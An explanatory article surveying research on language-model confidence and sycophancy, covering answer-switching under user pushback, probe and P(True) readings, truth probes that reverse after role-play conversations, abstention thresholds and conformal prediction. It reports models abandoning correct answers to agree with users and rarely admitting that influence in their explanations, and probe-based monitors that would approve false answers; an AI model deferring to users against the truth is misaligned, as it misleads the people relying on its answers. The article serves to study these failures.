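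Newer and larger models are less likely to change their answers when a user challenges them without giving a reason, but they still change some. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and an explicit false claim changed 15% to 34%. The reasoning model o3 abandoned a correct judgment under false pressure in 18% of trials. Small effects can also build up over repeated challenges. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, repeating "Think again" over nine turns lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash by about 10%.

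### Models give way more often when they were unsure

If a model was guessing, following the user's suggestion may be sensible. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, therefore measured uncertainty before applying any pressure. They asked a model each multiple-choice question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and checked whether all its answers agreed. In a separate conversation, the model chose one of four options, and the user then suggested a fifth, which was always wrong. The table shows how often models switched to the suggested option in two of the four subjects, split by whether their earlier answers had all agreed.

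| | Economics, unanimous | Economics, divided | Business, unanimous | Business, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5% | 21.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% | 77.2% | 10.0% | 53.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.6% | 12.4% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Average of seven models | 10.1% | 37.6% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Self-consistency at the first turn predicts fairly well whether a model will keep its answer after the user disagrees. The answers it keeps may still be wrong, because a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample. Guo and colleagues did not distinguish between switches away from right answers and switches away from wrong ones.

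They call switching after unanimous samples pure sycophancy because the model was certain. But unanimous samples don't show that the model was certain. A model that gives an answer 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of giving it in all 100 samples. Still, a 1% doubt could hardly justify switching to a random wrong option in 10% or 16% of cases. Uncertainty therefore explains part of the switching, but some of it is deference to the user.

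In reasoning models, we can measure how confidence in the true answer falls as the model comes to accept the user's wrong answer. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on science questions that they could usually answer correctly. In each conversation, the user talked about personal circumstances or doubts, then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, Duszenko measured the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer. A value of 0 means the two are equally likely.

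In one conversation, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed a grandmother's village, then suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are typical events at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The model first favors the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, with a log ratio of +5.4. In its fifth sentence, it refers to the tsunami and leans toward the user's answer, and the ratio falls to −2.4. Across the models, Duszenko found that agreement with the user built up during the reasoning instead of being settled by the prompt. The models therefore often still favored the correct answer when they began reasoning, and a score taken then would miss the later change.

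Readers can't rely on a model's explanation to show that the user's suggestion influenced its answer. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), only 1.5% of explanations mentioned this influence. The reasoning traces in Duszenko's study were more revealing. The word "user" appeared ten times as often in the sentences that committed a model to the wrong answer as in those that committed it to the right one.

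### Four readings of the same conversation

Tran also compared confidence readings before and after the user objected with a wrong answer. The comparison covers 195 of the Qwen2.5-7B conversations, in which accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.44.

| Reading | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Probe, tested on held-out questions | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
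| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |

Before the user objected, three of the readings separated right from wrong answers about equally well. Afterwards, only P(True) still separated them as well as before. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.845 on average. The model gave the user's answer, but when asked whether that answer was true, it assigned "True" a very low probability. At least in this setting, the model changed its answer without rating the new one as correct.

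Sequence likelihood measures how probable an answer's words are given the conversation so far, and the conversation can raise that probability without making the answer correct. For example, the model is likely to repeat an answer that it or the user has already written. When Tran asked Qwen to answer again, or agreed with it, average likelihood rose by 0.14 even though accuracy fell slightly. This explanation also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that Llama's likelihoods stayed better calibrated when they were calculated without the conversation.

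Verbalized confidence is harder to interpret. Its ECE improved, but Qwen's ratings were far too low, averaging 0.28 before the objection and 0.10 after it, about 0.3 below accuracy both times. Its AUROC rose from close to chance to a moderately useful level, so the ratings were better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones after the persuasion. Verbalized confidence fell on every dataset Tran tried with Qwen2.5-7B but in no other model family, and in Phi-4 it rose after all four main types of message. Tran had predicted before the experiment that persuasion would raise verbalized confidence but not the probe's score, and reports that this prediction failed.

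The evidence for P(True)'s advantage comes from one model, one dataset and one type of message. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on the same dataset and found that the ECE of P(True) rose from 31 to 38 points after a pushback, while the ECE of verbalized confidence rose from 44 to 58. They used different prompts, and most of their messages proposed no alternative answer for the model to copy. They measured calibration but not ranking, so P(True) may also have kept its AUROC in their experiment.

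### A probe frozen at the first turn

The probe in this comparison was trained only on first-turn answers, and Tran kept its weights fixed afterwards. If its score tracked correctness, it should rise when the model switches to a right answer, fall when the model switches to a wrong one, and stay roughly level when the answer stays wrong. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score moved as expected in the first two cases, but it also rose by 0.38 on average when Tran asked the model to answer again and the model kept its wrong answer.

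Tran interprets the score as following the answer the model keeps. This could plausibly happen because a model's firm first-turn answers are more often right than its hesitant ones, so a probe trained to detect right answers may partly learn to detect firmness. Once an answer is in the conversation, repeating it is easy, and the hidden states may come to resemble those of firm answers. The probe would then score a repeated error somewhat like a well-established fact.

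The figure of 0.38 exaggerates the effect, however. Tran computed it on the questions used to train the probe, whose right and wrong answers the probe had separated perfectly. Wrong answers therefore started with scores near 0, and almost any change in the hidden states would have raised them. To remove this problem, Tran trained the probe on some questions and tested it on others. The average changes for answers that stayed wrong were:

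| Model | After a request to answer again | After agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.07 (not distinguishable from 0) | +0.02 (not distinguishable from 0) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Mistral-7B, Phi-4 | negative | negative |

The effect holds for two of six models, so it isn't a general property of probes. Even for those two, the probe may simply have worked less well after the first turn. In that case, scores for wrong answers would drift up toward the average and scores for right answers would drift down. If the probe followed persistence instead, both would rise. The held-out test covered only answers that stayed wrong, whose scores would rise under either explanation, so it can't separate the two.

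They have the same consequence for a developer. Tran's probe scored 79 of 80 persistent errors higher after the request to answer again, so a developer who trusted answers whose scores had risen would have trusted nearly all of these errors. Persistence alone was also a poor guide to correctness, since the model kept all 81 wrong answers and 114 of the 119 right ones after that request. It may be more informative after a real challenge, as in the conversations about Henry IV, where a model has some reason to reconsider.

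Asking again up to the fifth turn fixed only 2 of the 81 persistent errors, and starting a new chat fixed none. The new chat was almost certain to fail, because the model always chose its most probable token and so would tend to give the same answer to the same question. Supplying the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of the persistent errors and 62% of the answers that had stayed right. Abstaining was therefore some evidence that an answer was wrong, but rejecting every answer on which the model abstained would have discarded most of the right ones.

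### A direction for truth that reverses

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe conversations after which a fixed probe ranks false answers above true ones. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used yes-or-no questions, balanced so that each answer was right half the time. They put "Yes" and "No" in turn after each question and read the hidden state at the answer word. The probe, a logistic regression trained on general questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, gave each answer a score φ that was higher the more factual the answer appeared.

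For a set of questions Q with right answers a⁺ and wrong answers a⁻, their margin score is

$$\text{margin}=\sum_{q\in Q}\bigl[\varphi(q,a^{+})-\varphi(q,a^{-})\bigr].$$

If the right answer to one question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the total. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative total means that the direction now scores the wrong answers as more factual overall. The margin compares a right and a wrong answer at the same point, so unlike the gold answer's score alone, it doesn't change when all scores rise or fall together.

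Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The margin for other science questions then turned negative. But in ordinary use the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give, so a regression could have learned to detect either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that if a probe is trained only on cases where the two coincide, we cannot tell which one it detects. A below-chance score therefore doesn't prove that the model no longer represents the truth.

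For their main experiments, Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day questions in the training data, labelled with the real answers. The expected answers to these questions are false, so the regression had to find a direction that followed truth rather than the expected answer. The researchers then inserted prewritten conversations before the test questions. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, it begins by explaining the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god.

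The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but for questions on the topic of each conversation it became negative. The model's own answers changed in the same way:

| Accuracy on questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
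| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers treat the claim that the model has subjective experiences as false. Some philosophers would dispute that, so the chakra questions are the clearer case. The model got every chakra question wrong, and a monitor based on the probe would have tended to approve its answers. Testing the monitor on general facts during the conversation would not have revealed the problem.

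The margin hardly moved after a story about a civilization inside the sun, which the model had supposedly written at the user's request. A story about a language model gaining consciousness had more effect, but much less than the conversation on that subject. The stories and conversations differed in content as well as form, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of labelling something as fiction. Smaller versions of Gemma 3 also changed less, with a somewhat weaker reversal at 12 billion parameters and little change at 4 billion.

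### Changed belief, role-play or a probe out of its range

The reversal was easy to undo, which counts against reading it as a change of belief, since a belief should have some stability, even though the model's answers and hidden states moved together. When Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticized its own earlier replies brought the margin much of the way back, though not above zero.

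Lampinen and colleagues favor role-play as the explanation, with the hidden states adjusting to the part the model is playing. This accounts for the swings in the argument and the weaker effect of stories. It also fits the finding that conversations written by other models worked about as well as one Gemma had produced itself, since a model can take on a role from a script regardless of who wrote it.

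Role-playing alone, however, does not seem to reverse a truth probe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures who would have held false beliefs, such as Darwin, whose contemporaries believed that an invisible aether carried light. The model played the roles convincingly, but its probe scores changed little. Even after the model was trained on in-character examples, the scores for false claims that the figure would have believed moved only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones.

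Sturgeon and colleagues also challenged the role-playing models with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After the in-character training, Llama's reaction still depended on whether a claim was true. It had stated both true and false claims in character, but it defended 65% of the true claims that the figure would have accepted and only 14% of the false ones. Models also defended claims with higher probe scores more often, with the rate rising from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average score to 27% at one above.

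The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly used statements about history and science, and assigned the role through instructions or training. In the chakra conversation, the model had apparently been making the false claims itself for several turns, and the questions were about those claims. A role may need this kind of build-up before it affects the hidden states. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than what the model believes. After a long conversation about chakras, "yes" is the more coherent reply to a question about their power.

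Given that warning, the remaining possibility is that the probe's score no longer tracks truth in these conversations. Such probes are normally sensitive to context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, had already found that the probes' predictions depend on related sentences earlier in the text. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how added context changes the direction and length of the vector that separates true from false statements. Lampinen and colleagues trained their regression on general questions with either no conversation or the opposite-day prompt. Their training data didn't include a model defending claims from its own earlier turns, so the direction they found may not track truth there.

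The probe still worked for general facts in the same conversations, so it had not broken down completely. But this doesn't establish what its score means for the disputed claims. One steering experiment also suggests that a direction's effect can depend on the conversation. In an empty chat, pushing the hidden states along one direction made the model answer "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same intervention made it answer "no" more often, while in the consciousness conversation it worked as expected.

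A further experiment could test whether the hidden states no longer contain the information about correctness or the original probe used the wrong direction. Researchers could train a new probe on answers given in many such conversations, labelled by whether they are actually true, and test it on conversations and topics it had not seen. If it ranked true answers above false ones, the information would still be in the hidden states. If it failed, a better probe might still succeed, but it would be less plausible that the model retains the truth behind its role.

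## What can be done when nobody knows the true answer?

A user who asks a real question has no answer key, so a deployed system cannot run a method that takes the true answer to that question as an input. Methods that need keys only for research or development remain possible. Researchers use keys to study a model, as in the city game, and developers use them before release to train a probe or choose a confidence threshold on past questions with known answers.

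Tran's experiments with retrieved evidence show how much a system loses when it has no answer key while answering. Tran took TriviaQA questions that a model had answered wrongly twice, used keyword search to pick a sentence from documents about each question, and added it to the conversation. Across four models, adding the best sentence that contained the correct answer corrected 67% to 76% of these errors, while adding the best sentence without it corrected only 2% to 12%. On questions that the models had answered correctly twice, adding a sentence without the answer cut accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

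One safeguard is a gate, a rule that determines whether the model sees the evidence. Tran tested a gate that admitted a passage only if it contained the gold answer. With Llama on TriviaQA, this cut harm, the rate at which evidence turned right answers into wrong ones, from 17.9% to 3.8%. The net gain in correct answers rose from 15.9 to 27.4 per 100 questions, though results on a second dataset were mixed.

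A deployed system can't use that gate, so Tran also tried one that looked for the model's own answer in the passage. It repaired only 2% to 12% of errors, probably because a passage that corrects a wrong answer may not mention that answer. If the model wrongly answers Delhi, for example, the gate will block a passage that shows the city is Bogor without mentioning Delhi. A passage that does mention Delhi is unlikely to change the model's answer.

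### Answering only above a threshold

Self-relative scores are still available. For example, a system can ask for another clue when P(Sufficient) is low. Labelled past questions can make such scores more trustworthy. MTCal was trained on labelled conversations to correct the overconfidence that follows an objection. The correctness predictor of Xiao and colleagues, given labels for only 5% of a new dataset, matched the calibration of a predictor trained on that dataset.

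The most direct way to use a confidence score is to have the system answer only when the score reaches a threshold, and abstain otherwise. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk as the average loss on those questions. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given.

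Suppose a developer has graded ten past answers. The six correct answers had confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.55, and the four wrong ones had 0.85, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.30.

| Threshold | Answers given | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% |

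The last row looks better than it is. If the true error rate above 0.90 were 30%, two answers in a row would still be right 49% of the time. When all n accepted answers in a test are right, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

That bound is 78% after two answers without a mistake and falls to 5% after 59. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, a method that accounts for this by choosing the threshold from an upper bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate.

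Abstention helps more when the score ranks answers well. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin let a probe reject 30% of a model's answers, which raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 percentage points. But the probe of early reasoning added nothing measurable to a baseline that used agreement among several samples for the same question. A developer with enough compute to sample each question several times may therefore not need that probe.

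### How often frontier models guess

A model can also abstain without any outside threshold, by saying that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions not attempted}}.$$

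The formula leaves out right answers, so the rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, both 4%, but Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model and GPT-6.2 Astra the second most accurate, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

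The hallucination rate is not the share of a model's answers that are wrong. If a is the model's accuracy over all questions and h is its hallucination rate, it answers a share h(1 − a) of the questions wrongly. Leaving aside partial answers, the chance that an answer it gives is right is

$$\frac{a}{a+h(1-a)}.$$

The first three rows below use launch results from *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 follow from its accuracy of 79% and its net score of 67, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

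| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 2026 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 87% |

GPT-5 guessed far more readily than Claude 4.5 Haiku, yet an answer from either was about equally likely to be right. Haiku guessed less but also knew less. Claude Fable 5.2 still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but there are few of those. (The 2025 and 2026 rows use different versions of the test. The newer one drops questions that had become too easy.)

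These averages can help a user choose a model, but they are little help in judging a single answer. Someone who knew only the last row could assign 87% confidence to every answer from Claude Fable 5.2. This would be well calibrated on questions like those in the test but wouldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The user's question may also be much easier or harder than the test questions, or come late in a long conversation.

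### A set of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the gold answer with a probability the developer chooses. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) describes the usual version for questions with a fixed list of options. For each labelled past question, the developer records the probability the model gave to the gold answer. These probabilities determine a cut-off, and the set for a new question includes every option whose probability reaches it.

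Suppose the developer wants 80% and has nine past games, in which the model gave the gold city these probabilities:

0.90, 0.82, 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.41, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05

The cut-off is the eighth highest, 0.20. In a new game the model gives Bogor 0.35, Chiang Mai 0.30, Bengaluru 0.22 and Delhi 0.08, with the rest spread over other cities, so the set is Bogor, Chiang Mai and Bengaluru. A system could answer when the set contains only one city and ask for another clue otherwise.

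The 80% comes from a counting argument. Add the new game to the nine old ones and rank all ten by the probability of the gold city. If the new game is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. The set contains the gold city whenever the new game ranks among the top eight, which has a probability of 8/10. In general, with n past questions and a permitted failure rate of α, the cut-off is the probability in place

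$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

counted from the highest and rounded up to a whole number. Nothing in the argument requires the model to be calibrated or even accurate. A poor model simply produces large sets.

The recorded numbers measure the model's confidence in the true answer, so this measurement is useful in deployment. The developer computes it on past questions, where the true answer is known, and applies only the cut-off to new questions.

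The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because it holds only on average over questions. In this field, coverage means the chance that the set contains the gold answer, not the share of questions answered. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that easy prompts can have more than the guaranteed coverage while hard ones have less. For example, coverage of 98% on the easiest four-fifths of questions and 58% on the rest averages 90%. With a finite number of examples, an exact guarantee for each prompt is impossible without strong assumptions.

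90% coverage also doesn't mean that 90% of one-member sets are right. Out of 100 sets, ten may miss the gold answer. If 30 sets have one member and all ten misses are among those 30, a system that answers only in those cases is wrong a third of the time. Methods like COIN control that error rate directly, which is closer to what a user of single answers needs.

### Why dialogue strains the guarantee

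The counting argument requires exchangeability, which means that the new case could equally well have taken any place among the labelled ones. A dialogue can break this even when the questions stay the same, because the model's probabilities depend on everything said before. Hu and Su calibrated on answers that models gave alone. When the models then saw several others agree on a wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. A developer who calibrates on first-turn answers should expect a similar problem once users object. Calibrating on whole conversations would help, but only if future users object about as often and in the same ways as users did in the labelled conversations.

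The system's own actions make the match harder to maintain. A question it asks at turn 2 affects what the user says at turn 3. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents, whose earlier decisions change the situations they face later. It adds that better calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration for the whole run.

Errors are also harder to limit when the system chooses when to stop. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) applied conformal prediction to debates between models, and its guarantee applies to each round separately, provided the round is chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a system that picks the round based on the prediction sets. Suppose coverage is 90% at each of four turns, and the system answers at the first turn where one candidate is left. The 10% of dialogues where the set misses the true answer may be different at each turn,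 so up to 40% of dialogues could end with a wrong answer. Raising coverage to 97.5% at every turn caps the total at 4 × 2.5% = 10%, but it makes the sets larger, so the user has to answer more questions.

Two methods from 2026 more directly address when to stop. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents MiCP as the first conformal framework for language models that work over several turns. MiCP decides at each turn whether to stop while preserving the coverage of the final set. The paper's examples are systems that repeatedly retrieve documents or use tools, so it doesn't show what happens when a user argues with the model.

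*Conf-Gen* (2026) studies a chatbot that can either answer or ask the user to clarify. A language model rates how ambiguous the question still is, and labelled conversations determine how low the rating must be before the chatbot answers. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions. The guarantee is close to what P(Sufficient) is meant to measure, and in both cases the model can still answer a clear question incorrectly.

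### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer who moves to a new kind of question may have no labelled examples. Agreement between different models can still give a rough idea of accuracy. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and spread them evenly over four wrong answers. They agree on the right answer in 64% of cases and on a wrong one in 1%, so an answer they share is right 98% of the time. If they instead make exactly the same mistakes, their agreement rises from 65% to 100%, but their answers are still right only 80% of the time.

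In several recent studies, models' mistakes differed enough that agreement among the models tracked their accuracy. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used three models to infer people's ethnicity from their names. Across eight settings, the models' agreement correlated with their accuracy at 0.94. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on the symbols used in eye examinations. How often a model agreed with the most common answer correlated with its accuracy at 0.998, again over only eight points. On one chart, however, every symbol pointed right and the models shared a tendency to answer "right", so they could agree and be correct without reading the symbols.

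Label-free methods are better at ranking models than at estimating their accuracy. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), two such methods put models in nearly the correct order, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but overestimated their accuracy by 0.10 and 0.14 on average.

Models can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *NepPlural* (2026), models sorted Nepali comments about migration by the kind of persona each one expressed. When they had to choose a persona for every comment, their shared instructions led them to agree, but they did poorly against human labels, mainly because they assigned personas to comments that had none. A quality check based on agreement would have accepted the models' labels. When the models could abstain, they scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a native speaker scored 0.75.

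The test of belief updating in *Martingale Score* needs no key either. For each question, a separate model reads the reasoning and rates the belief it expresses before and after a step, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fit

$$b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,b_{\text{before}}+\varepsilon,$$

and the score is β₁. It should be 0 for a rational reasoner. If it is 0.10, a belief that starts at 0.8 moves, on average, 0.04 further upward than one that starts at 0.4, so the model tends to reinforce its initial leaning. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject when models reasoned step by step.

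On forecasting questions, the researchers could compare the score with accuracy once the events had happened. Forecasts tended to be worse when the score was further from 0, and at about 0.04 they were worse than always saying 50%. The study didn't demonstrate the same link for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper. A score of 0 doesn't imply accuracy, because a model that never changes its mind also gets 0. Since the score describes a collection of questions, a developer can use it as a warning about a model's reasoning, but a user can't use it to decide whether to believe a particular answer.

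### When the key is wrong

All methods that learn from labelled questions inherit the mistakes in those labels. In Tran's second replication study, changing the labels changed a conclusion. Tran had decided in advance that the claim that follow-ups supplying no answer rarely help would fail for a model if any such follow-up repaired at least 15% of its persistent errors. With string matching, the best such follow-up repaired 15 of Llama-3-8B's 160 errors, or 9.4%. Tran then used labels from a language-model judge, and had a model read the answers on which the judge and the string matcher disagreed. The count rose to 24 of 160, exactly 15%, so the claim failed for Llama-3-8B.

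But under the new labels, nine of the 24 "repaired" answers had been right from the start. When Tran also used these labels to decide which answers had originally been wrong, the repair rate was 15 of 149, or 10.1%, and the claim held again. Neither scorer is fully reliable. String matching would accept "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the gold answer is Edward Hopper, and the judge fell short of the accuracy Tran had required in advance. Two people independently labelled a sample and agreed on 253 (93%) of the 272 cases that both found clear.

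How an experimenter collects answers can also distort the labels. Kirin first limited a model's solutions to school arithmetic problems to 224 tokens, and 60.6% of all solutions were marked correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the solutions with a readable final answer were correct. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second excludes solutions without a readable final answer, but many of the solutions first marked wrong had simply been cut off by the limit. A probe trained on the first set of labels would partly learn to predict which solutions are long.

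Even carefully maintained tests contain mistakes. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised "ambiguous or erroneous questions" in version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, released in October. Such mistakes matter more as models improve. If 5% of gold answers are wrong, a model that is always right and always 100% confident will appear to have 95% accuracy and an ECE of 0.05. A conformal set has the same weakness, because its guarantee applies to the answer in the key, which may be wrong.

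### When the answer can be checked later

Sometimes nobody knows the answer in advance, but anyone can check it once the model has proposed it. For Kirin's logic questions, a program determines whether the conclusion follows by building a truth table, which goes through every combination of true and false for the basic statements, so nobody has to write the answer key. Similarly, software tests can check code, and proof checkers can check formal mathematics. But code can pass its tests and still fail on a case they leave out. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its premises, but a person still has to make sure that the formal theorem states what they meant to prove.

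A checker that works at the time of use can replace a confidence score, since the system can keep sampling until an answer passes. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, a perfect judge choosing among 1,000 samples would have roughly doubled the models' accuracy. A checker can come close to a perfect judge for mathematics and code, but no such judge exists for facts about authors and record labels.

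Other answers can be checked only later, such as a forecast or a diagnosis that later tests confirm or rule out. The results come too late for the user who asked, but a developer can use them to recalibrate the score or move the threshold. If people follow up only on the answers the system gave, the results are a biased sample. Errors among those answers can show that the threshold is too low, but to find out whether it is too high, the developer would also have to check a random sample of the answers the system withheld.
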